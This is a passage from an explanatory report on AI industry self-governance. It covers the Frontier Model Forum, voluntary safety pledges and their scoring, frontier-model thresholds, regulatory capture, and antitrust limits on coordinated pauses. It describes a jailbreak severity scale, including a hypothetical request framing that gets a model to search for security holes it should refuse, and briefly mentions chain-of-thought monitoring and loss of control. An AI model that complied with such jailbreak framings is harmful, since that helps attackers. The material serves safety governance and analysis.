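These are reasonable points about how to design a law, and the Forum does not oppose mandatory reporting as such. But almost all of its warnings are about requiring too much of companies. It wants the companies that would have to report to help define what counts as an incident. It also thinks voluntary channels are generally better for less serious events and near misses. The Forum's own channel reaches only its members, so five competitors might learn of a near miss at one lab without any government hearing of it, unless the developer chose to brief officials separately. Two days after publishing the brief, the Forum was due to present the same distinctions at a workshop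 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, in slides titled *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response*.

Meserole took a similar position before the House subcommittee that June, saying he would not advocate specific policy measures because the Forum needed to remain a trusted source of information. Most of his testimony was informative. He argued that the new models' hacking abilities were dangerous but should not have surprised policymakers, because they followed a trend that had been visible for almost two years.

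Meserole also told the subcommittee that it should strengthen existing channels for sharing information before creating new ones, and that building on trusted relationships would work better than "standing up new institutions from scratch". The existing channels he listed included the Forum's own. He asked for clearer guidance on what companies could share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public might get access to information they had volunteered to the government. None of this endorsed a particular bill, so it may well have complied with the Forum's policy, but it was still policy advice that favoured arrangements the Forum's members had already built.

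### How the Forum sets a standard

The Jailbreak Rating Framework of November 2026 illustrates how the members turn an idea into a standard. It is a common scale for rating how serious a cyber jailbreak is. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compared it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. Without a shared scale, two companies can rate the same jailbreak differently and spend time on minor problems while a dangerous one goes unaddressed.

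The framework combines scores in four categories, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*:

- Capability gain is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do.
- Capability scope is the range of harmful tasks it makes possible.
- Ease of deployment is how readily someone can put it to use.
- Ease of discovery is how readily someone can find the technique.

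The idea seems to have come largely from one member, Anthropic, which published a draft scale at the beginning of July 2026 with nearly the same four categories: capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic hoped the scale would let developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. The draft appeared as Anthropic restored access to its Claude Fable 5 model after a brief suspension caused by export controls. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were already helping to write it.

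Security experts from the member companies then worked with the Forum's staff on the version it released. OpenAI, a direct rival that Resilient Cyber had not named among the contributors to the draft, endorsed the result. That endorsement is a gain, because a scale is much more useful if competitors accept it. The process also shows how one lab's method can become the industry's in about four months without anyone outside the industry voting on it.

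Anthropic's draft includes an example of how a jailbreak would be rated. Suppose a researcher finds a way of framing a request that gets a model to look for security holes it should refuse to look for. The model finds some that other public tools miss, but many of its answers are wrong and an expert has to sort them, so the capability gain is moderate. The jailbreak works on only one type of software flaw, so its scope is fairly low. Anyone can paste in the text and get results, so it is easy to deploy. The researcher needed months to find it and told only the developer, so it is hard to discover. Overall, it would probably rate in the middle.

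If someone then posts the text online, the discovery score rises to the maximum and the overall rating may go up, even though the model hasn't changed. A year later, free tools may find the same security holes just as well. The capability gain would then be zero, and under Anthropic's draft the jailbreak would drop to the lowest level regardless of its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. Helping an attacker find it would have been serious in December 2021, when it was new, but would add nothing now that every scanner detects it.

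Measuring harm against what attackers already have makes sense if the purpose is to decide which problem to fix first. But a jailbreak then looks less serious when competing models have poor safeguards, because an attacker could use one of those instead. The whole industry could become more dangerous while each company's ratings improved. Anthropic's draft partly addresses this by letting assessors raise a score that seems to underestimate the real risk, though they cannot lower scores.

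Outsiders can send comments on the framework until 21 December 2026. The Forum says it will review them "in consultation with our members" and incorporate relevant input. The member companies and the Forum's staff decide what is relevant, and the announcement includes no appeal process, though the companies have no formal veto. The Forum has also promised to test whether different assessors give similar ratings, which would be a useful check on the method regardless of who controls it.

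A published scale could help the researchers who find jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Gleave and co-authors, argues that labs dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and may never act on it. It also objects that the companies' reward programmes for certain jailbreaks grade submissions against criteria the researcher cannot see. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies. With public criteria, a researcher can at least challenge a low score on its merits. However, the Forum's announcement sets no deadline for fixing even the most severe jailbreak, so a company could agree with the researcher's rating and still do nothing.

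### Does the Forum have power over its members?

Nothing the Forum has published gives it the power to fine, suspend or expel a member, or to inspect a member's models. The limits on using shared information come closest to an enforceable rule, but the Forum has not said what happens to a company that breaks them. The Forum's list of publications up to July 2026 contains no assessment of any individual member's conduct. The Forum has no public procedure for responding if one of its six members releases a model in breach of that member's own safety framework.

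The Forum has nevertheless done some things that its members were not already doing. The sharing agreement gave competitors a legal and technical channel that none of them could have built alone, and the fund paid for new tests. The jailbreak scale may become another example if companies all use it the same way. The reports on safety frameworks add less because they mostly compile existing practices.

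All of these help the members with problems they wanted to solve anyway. No leading lab is publicly known to have delayed, changed or dropped a product because the Forum required it. This is weaker evidence of entrenchment than it may seem, because a body that cannot impose a burdensome rule on Google or OpenAI cannot easily impose one on their smaller rivals either. If the Forum protects its members, it does so mainly by deciding which risks and measurements others treat as standard.

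### The case for a body without enforcement

The Forum defends its design in the May 2026 brief by arguing that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear that what they reveal will lead to a penalty, a lawsuit or an advantage for a competitor. An engineer who discovers a serious flaw is more likely to warn other labs if the people receiving the warning can't punish the company for it. The Forum also prefers narrow agreements to broad ones because narrow agreements bring together the teams who work on a particular danger and give them information they can use.

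Secrecy has a similar justification. Publications about AI and cyberattacks can help attackers, so the Forum has experts review them before release, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream*. The science is also changing quickly, so a binding rule based on the testing methods of April 2025 might have forced companies to keep running tests that no longer suited their models, whereas the Forum can revise a technical report at any time.

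This is a strong argument for protecting warnings between companies, but a much weaker defence of the rest of the Forum's design, because appointing an outside board member or publishing a count of exchanges would not expose an engineer who reported a flaw. If the body to which companies admit problems should not punish them, then a regulator, or a separate standards body such as the planned SAFA, would have to set binding rules and check compliance. The Forum partly accepts this when it describes mandatory reporting to governments as a complement to voluntary sharing.

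## What did AI companies promise governments, and did they keep their word?

The four founders of the Frontier Model Forum promised the White House that they would "establish or join" a forum for developing shared safety standards, and they launched theirs five days later. This was one of the few commitments that anyone could check within a week. Most of the others concerned work inside the companies, which outsiders had no right to inspect.

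### The eight White House commitments

The full text runs to about three pages and appears in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies committed to:

1. Red-team their models, which means having people inside and outside the company try to make them behave dangerously.
2. Work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments.
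3. Protect unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, from hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying them.
5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, through watermarks or similar methods.
6. Publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and how people should and should not use them.
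7. Prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

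Little is public about how the White House and the companies negotiated the commitments. In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of the four companies that went on to found the Forum. The White House held a second meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. The administration also consulted twenty foreign governments about the commitments. Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July to discuss the risks of AI, but the White House did not list them among those it had consulted on the text. The incumbents seem to have had a much better chance to shape the wording than their critics.

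The firmest clauses are about security. Companies promised to give access to model weights only to staff whose jobs require it, and to run a programme for detecting insider threats as strong as the one protecting their most valuable trade secrets. These promises are demanding, but companies have good commercial reasons to guard their weights anyway. The clauses about other people's interests are the vaguest. Companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams and protecting children, and almost any activity in these areas could count as compliance.

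The July text also had a large gap. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else already on the market. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore release a new model without testing it under the pledge. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. This brought in companies that were trying to catch up.

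Neither version set deadlines or penalties. Some commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, as Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody revoked the commitments. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so the commitments should still apply by their own terms. But the White House never set up a way to monitor them, and the text is now in an archive of the Biden administration's website.

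### How the companies scored

In the first comprehensive check on the commitments, Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The promise about model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company stores its weights securely, looks for insider threats and limits access to the staff who need it.

Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They gave a point only if the company itself had published enough evidence by the end of 2024, and they ignored leaks and press reports. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague.

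The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. Scores also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Companies without audio or image models got the points automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 companies reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
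| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
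| Outside reporting of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The study contains two averages for the commitment on model weights because Palantir's score is 0% in the text and 100% in the results table. With either figure, this commitment has the lowest average. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best among the large developers, with two of the three points each.

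The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. They averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. A small part of this gap comes from the rubric, since companies could earn a point by belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and most that earned it were Forum members. But one point is worth only about three percentage points, and the gap is almost 34.

The Forum should not get credit for the rest, because its members are large developers with staff to write safety reports, and it only admits companies that already publish such material. All six had also signed the commitments in July 2023. The seventh July signatory, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored 37%. Its score isn't a fair test of whether membership matters more than signing early, because Microsoft had hired most of its staff by the time of the scoring. Some of the other low scorers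 hardly build models. Wang and colleagues argue that asking such companies for stronger protection of model weights made little sense, and that future pledges should fit each company's role.

### Why a low score is not a broken promise

The study measures what companies disclosed, and a company can keep a promise without publishing proof. Only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish anything. A company with excellent security for its weights would score zero if it stayed silent to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could weaken it, but they point out that at least one company had met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure must be possible.

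The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The average of 53% therefore means that a careful reader could find public evidence for about half of what the companies had said they would do, not that they kept about half of their promises.

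The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but it would have done that anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did to meet each promise, which would help show whether the promise changed their behavior.

At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their systems to government testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This promise to let a named body do a specific thing was much easier to check than a promise to invest in security. The institute knew whether it had received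 access, so nobody had to infer the companies' conduct from their websites.

### Seoul: a promise with a date

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The 16 original signatories were a more international group than the companies that signed the White House commitments. They included Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China, as well as Elon Musk's xAI. The total later rose to 20.

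The central promise was that each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework would define the thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model. The White House commitments were much weaker, since a company could have met all eight and still released a model it knew to be dangerous.

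The weakness was that each company chose its own thresholds. At Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union set out to develop shared thresholds in time for the French summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The French summit ended without any shared thresholds.

The deadline did have an effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the summit opened. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in its 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten of the twelve were among the original 16 signatories. The six signatories missing from the list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. xAI published only a draft by the deadline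 and finished its framework in August 2025, three months after its own target date.

METR found that most of the frameworks describe capabilities that would call for extra precautions, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and include plans for securing model weights and limiting misuse. This is a real change from July 2023, when no leading lab had published such a policy. But METR only compared the documents and did not test whether the companies followed their frameworks.

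*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, was harsher. It scored the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities that would make them pause development. These omissions are serious because the promise not to develop a model above an intolerable level of risk means little until someone has said what that level is.

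These percentages can't be compared with those for the White House commitments. SaferAI held the frameworks to standards that the companies had never promised to meet, so a company could keep its Seoul promise in full and still score badly. Wang and colleagues judged the companies against the wording of their own promises.

Companies and their critics have also disagreed about when a promise applies. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. Critics saw a breach of the Seoul commitments because the public was already using the model. If a company can decide which releases count, it can postpone almost any duty tied to a release.

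### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies control their frameworks, so they can rewrite them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made some of their promises depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, contained the strictest promise of the three. The company would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. The third version, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. It also strengthened disclosure by promising regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

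OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. Under the revised framework, OpenAI can adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

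Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 describes some of its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, and Google's adoption of them may depend on whether other developers do the same. Google argues that certain protections do little for society unless everyone uses them. If thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from a less careful company, securing Google's own weights won't stop them from getting one.

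Anthropic's main reason was also about competition. If a careful lab stops while careless ones continue, the careful lab loses its influence over the technology and the world may be no safer. Keeping a promise to stop alone puts a company at a disadvantage, so it may well abandon the promise when the time comes. Admitting this beforehand is arguably more honest.

However, a conditional promise can restrain a race only if it works in both directions, and the three companies' clauses mostly cover only when they may do less. Each company also judges for itself whether a rival's conduct has met the condition. In principle, one reckless developer could lead all three to loosen their safeguards. OpenAI's duty to announce any adjustment is useful because outsiders could at least see the change and dispute the reasons.

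Companies do sometimes hold back models. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Sam Altman said the next day that the company was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model. The halt is better evidence of restraint than anything in a published framework, because delaying a launch costs money. But OpenAI made the decision itself, and no outside body could have forced it to.

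### A second White House pledge

The day after OpenAI halted its rollout, President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have independent external auditors assess those controls and create a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before.

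Auditors are still an improvement on the 2023 White House commitments, which did not specify who would check compliance. But the accord is worded in terms of what the signatories "believe" and what companies "should" do, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, and it does not require anyone to adopt the safeguards.

The accord gained deadlines in December. The companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and to have their internal controls and review committees in place by 31 January 2027. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes these deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The accord is nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's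 *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The difference between binding and nonbinding may be small in practice. Outsiders will be able to see in January whether each company has hired an evaluator, as they could see in February 2025 which companies had published a framework. They may find it much harder to tell whether the evaluator was independent or saw anything important.

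### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026 shows how much the language of these pledges has changed. Governments and companies signed it together on 9 November, but the list of signatories was still changing afterwards. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Cohere and Hugging Face. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and drops the Japanese company Sakana AI.

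Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Amazon and xAI are also missing from both lists, so half of the Frontier Model Forum's six members did not sign. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, while Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the accord. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both White House texts, the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call. The leading labs have not all made the same promises, and a company that dislikes one pledge can point to another it has signed.

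Parts of the Paris Call are firmer than any commitment from 2023. Developers commit to having mechanisms that can shut down a model, including during training and internal use, whereas the White House commitments mostly concerned testing and reporting around public releases. The Paris Call also lists loss of control among the risks a common framework should cover, and includes a request that companies protect internal researchers who report problems. Four civil society groups supported the declaration, including SaferAI, which had given the companies' frameworks low marks a year earlier.

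Other clauses are easier to get around. Developers promise to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already allows some outside testing could read this as permission to carry on as before. The signatories also recognise the value of sharing timely information about incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. That is hardly stronger than the 2023 promise to "work toward" sharing such information.

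The Paris Call is weaker than the Seoul commitments on two points. It has no deadline, although the Seoul deadline prompted several of the frameworks released in February 2025, and it omits the promise to hold back a model whose risks a company cannot reduce. It also has no common risk limits, more than two years after 27 countries and the European Union set out to agree on some. The signatories say they will build a common framework for evaluating models, which might eventually include such limits.

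Since 2023, pledges have become more specific about what companies should set up, such as auditors, board committees and shutdown mechanisms. They remain vague about what a company must refuse to do, and none sets a penalty for breaking it. For example, the Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed in Britain in December 2026, call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", and LaCasse found it unclear whether they bind anyone.

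The strongest sentence in the Paris Call commits the signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that the competent national authorities establish or recognise. How much this requires of a company depends on its government. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, and the United States has neither signed the declaration nor passed a federal law that sets such standards for frontier models.

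## Who is left out of these bodies, and does it matter?

Mistral of France and Zhipu of China signed the Seoul commitments, but neither belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are all American. Campaign groups, universities and trade unions don't belong to it either. How exclusion affects them depends on what the Forum does. A developer outside an industry body may have to follow rules it had no part in writing, or may escape rules that bind its larger rivals.

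### Where the frontier begins

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) traces the use of "frontier" in policy to a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and co-authors, who applied it to highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. The Forum launched 20 days later. Policymakers and labs wanted a name for the few systems whose novelty made their risks hard to predict, but they have never agreed on how to recognise one. The Forum compares a model's capabilities with those of older models. Legislators prefer to count the arithmetic operations used to train it, because that number is easy to measure and hard to fake.

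| Source of the definition | What puts a model over the line | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | It outperforms every model in wide use for at least 12 months | None |
| EU AI Act | Its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | None |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning | Over $500 million a year for a "large" developer |
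| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million a year |

Suppose three developers each train a model. The first uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but less than half of the American ones. The second, a start-up with $50 million in revenue, uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so it has a frontier model under California law but is exempt from the duties that apply only to large developers. The third uses only 10²⁴ operations to build a small model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for a year. Its model is below all three computing thresholds but might meet the Forum's definition.

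These laws exempt most developers. Epoch AI, a research group, counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above the EU threshold in June 2025, and Rijo notes that far fewer exceed the American threshold. In California, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. Small open-weight developers fall far short of the size at which these duties apply. The revenue test also exempts a well-funded start-up that trains a very dangerous model before it has sold anything.

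This is awkward for the simplest version of the entrenchment argument, in which leading labs welcome strict rules because small rivals can't afford them. Industry has sometimes pushed for weaker rules instead. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports an interview with a European policy researcher who described industry attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising its computing thresholds, so that fewer models would count as advanced, and by widening its exemption for open-source models. A higher threshold can spare both small and large companies.

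Exclusion from the Forum also adds little to a small developer's compliance burden, since the Forum imposes no binding rules. But the developer doesn't receive the warnings that members share with one another. An open-weight developer may learn of a new jailbreak only when it becomes public, and by then it can't recall the copies of its model that people have downloaded. Warning an open-weight developer before it releases a model would therefore benefit both the developer and the public more than warning a closed lab would.

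A heavier burden could come later if the Forum's tests and rating scales become the normal way to show that a model is safe. Methods that suit a company running its model on its own servers may not suit one that publishes the weights.

### Which dangers count

As of the end of July 2026, six of the Frontier Model Forum's 11 most recent issue briefs mention biological threats in their titles, either alone or with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Others cover computer security and information sharing. None is about bias, labour or the concentration of power. All six members had promised the White House they would prioritise research on discrimination and privacy, so the Forum's agenda is narrower than its members' own pledges.

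The Forum gives some attention to loss of control. Its list of capabilities that members may warn one another about includes "model autonomy", and in January 2026 it published a brief on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how far people can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But that is one brief out of 11, and many safety advocates consider loss of control the most serious danger.

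Some of these gaps are more harmful than others. Courts and government agencies already handle discrimination and employment disputes, so people with those concerns have somewhere else to go, even if the existing law is inadequate. A body run by six very large companies is also a poor place to study whether those companies have too much power. Neglecting loss of control would do more harm because much of the evidence is in models the labs haven't released. If the labs' own body treats it as a minor subject, few outsiders can make up for that.

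Yacine Jernite has a more basic objection to the word "frontier". He heads work on machine learning and society at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In *Bigger, Better, and Shinier*, his slides for a February 2026 governance summit, Jernite (2026) asked who benefits from the framing and argued that a single frontier implies that bigger is better and that AI development should be centralised. He listed several other frontiers, including transparency, speed, small size and cheap training. Alibaba, for example, had trained the base of one coding model for less than $1.5 million. If governments defined advanced AI by transparency, today's leading labs might not rank first.

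Jernite also argued that much cheaper open models had caught up on benchmarks, and that the big companies' remaining advantage came from computing power and the data they collect from users. He wants regulators to look at data, computing power and the stories companies tell about AI. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this view, and part of his evidence complicates it. He cited research suggesting that customers spend over $25 billion more on proprietary models than on open ones with equal scores. One explanation he gave is that the proprietary models probably cover a broader range of uses. If so, the benchmarks on which open models have caught up leave out something important.

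Defenders of a narrow body can reply that the largest models have tended to show dangerous abilities first. In his House testimony, published as *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), Meserole pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws without human help. The company that trains such a model learns about the danger before anyone else. A handful of companies can also share details that they would never share with a hundred, and they might never agree on anything if they also had to settle how AI should affect wages.

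That is a good reason to keep a channel for security warnings small, but a much weaker reason for governments to treat the same six companies as representatives of AI safety in general. It also weakens over time if Jernite is right about costs, because once a cheap model can match last year's most dangerous one, the Forum will exclude many of the developers whose mistakes could cause a catastrophe.

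### Who has a formal voice

Civil society has no permanent role, although the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists it with industry and government as one of the groups the sharing mechanism was meant to connect. Academics can apply for grants or accept invitations to workshops. Workers have no role in any of the Forum's published arrangements, even though a company's engineers are often the first to know when it is ignoring its safety policy.

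Giving seats to academics would not automatically bring in independent views. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a well-known paper that called for AI policy based on science and evidence. Five of that paper's 17 authors had business affiliations that it did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. They may have sincerely believed what they wrote, but a legislator would have wanted to know about these affiliations. A governance body that appoints outside experts should at least require them to declare such ties.

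In an early account of how companies influence AI policy more widely, Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, heavy lobbying that achieves nothing isn't capture, and neither is a bad law that companies had no part in. Most commentators on AI use the term more narrowly, for a scheme in which established companies seek strict rules to keep out newcomers.

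The team held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts, mostly in the United States, from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a table of ways to exert influence and asked which ones mattered most in AI. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently.

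Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers consider. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in ten and control of information in nine. Most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak rules or none, and some mentioned rules that put too much weight on one goal. Interviewees did not agree on what the goals should be. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

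Most of the experts interviewed did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. Their opinions are informed, but the sample was small, and showing them a list of mechanisms may have prompted them to find examples. The interviews also took place before most of the companies had published safety frameworks and before the Forum had done much, so they are better evidence of what experts feared in early 2024 than of what has happened since.

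Later research is more critical. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), describes the influence of AI companies as a growing threat to the rule of law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers used news coverage of major international AI events to identify 27 patterns of corporate capture, and the companies' methods resemble those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are a good source for public attempts to influence policy but a poor one for private attempts, and they can seldom show that a law would have been different without the companies. By Wei and colleagues' definition, a list of techniques does not establish capture unless someone links them to an outcome.

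Agenda-setting featured prominently in the interviews, which suggests that outsiders most need a voice when topics are being chosen. If critics can only comment on a finished draft, as with the Forum's jailbreak scale, they can dispute a score or a definition, but the companies have already decided that the subject is cyberattacks.

### Why rivals may share warnings but not agree to stop

Even a body that wanted to restrain its members would face a legal obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), courts usually condemn the most harmful kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, as illegal "per se", without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason",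 weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Suppose one lab finds a jailbreak and warns a rival, which then decides on its own to delay a launch. The labs haven't agreed to restrict anything, and the warning makes the rival's product better. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Felstead thinks this kind of cooperation is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, as long as the companies don't also exchange prices or launch dates. But if the warned lab replies that it will hold back its model as long as the first lab does too, two competitors have agreed to limit what they sell.

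Good intentions may not be a defense under antitrust law. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition was unsafe. The court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of antitrust law, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recounts. So even if a court agreed to weigh the effects of an AI slowdown, it might refuse to count a lower risk of catastrophe in the slowdown's favor, because that is not a benefit to competition.

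Felstead applies the law to four ways of pausing development, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023:

- A lab pauses on its own, perhaps under public pressure. There is little legal risk because there is no agreement.
- Several labs sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails a test for dangerous capabilities. There is a considerable risk that a court would treat this as illegal per se.
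- Each lab separately hires the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports a failure at any of them. One company's failure still halts another's work, but an independent auditor with objective tests gives the labs an argument for the rule of reason.
- A law or regulation requires the pause. Complying with it does not violate antitrust law.

The labs therefore have the least freedom to make a binding promise that each will hold back if the others do, although that design would do most to stop a race between them. The Forum's lack of any rule delaying a member's product may reflect the members' interests, but critics should consider that the members' lawyers would probably have advised against such a rule anyway. Antitrust law doesn't explain why no outsider sits on the board, and an independent auditor or director might even make the Forum's work easier to defend in court.

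The problem became urgent in September 2026. Over nine hours on one Saturday that month, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Sam Altman said two days later that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

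On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on these public statements. They treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and if the engineers' case is a guide, they may not need to.

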